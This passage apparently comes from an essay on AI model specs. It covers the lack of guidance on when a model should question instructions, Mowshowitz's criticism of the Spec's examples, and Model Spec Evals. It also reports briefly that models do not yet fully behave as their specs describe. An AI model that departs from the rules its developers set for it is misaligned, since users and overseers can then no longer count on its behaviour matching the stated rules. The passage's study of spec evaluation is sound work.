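None of these documents specifies how confident a model should be, or how serious the likely mistake should be, before it questions an instruction. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) also notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

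Models don't always behave as the documents describe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released a set of tests for the earlier version. The tests cover as many of that version's statements as possible, with a few examples each. They can show whether a model asks before sending the angry email, but checking whether it was right about what the user would have wanted would require following real users to find out which instructions they later regretted.
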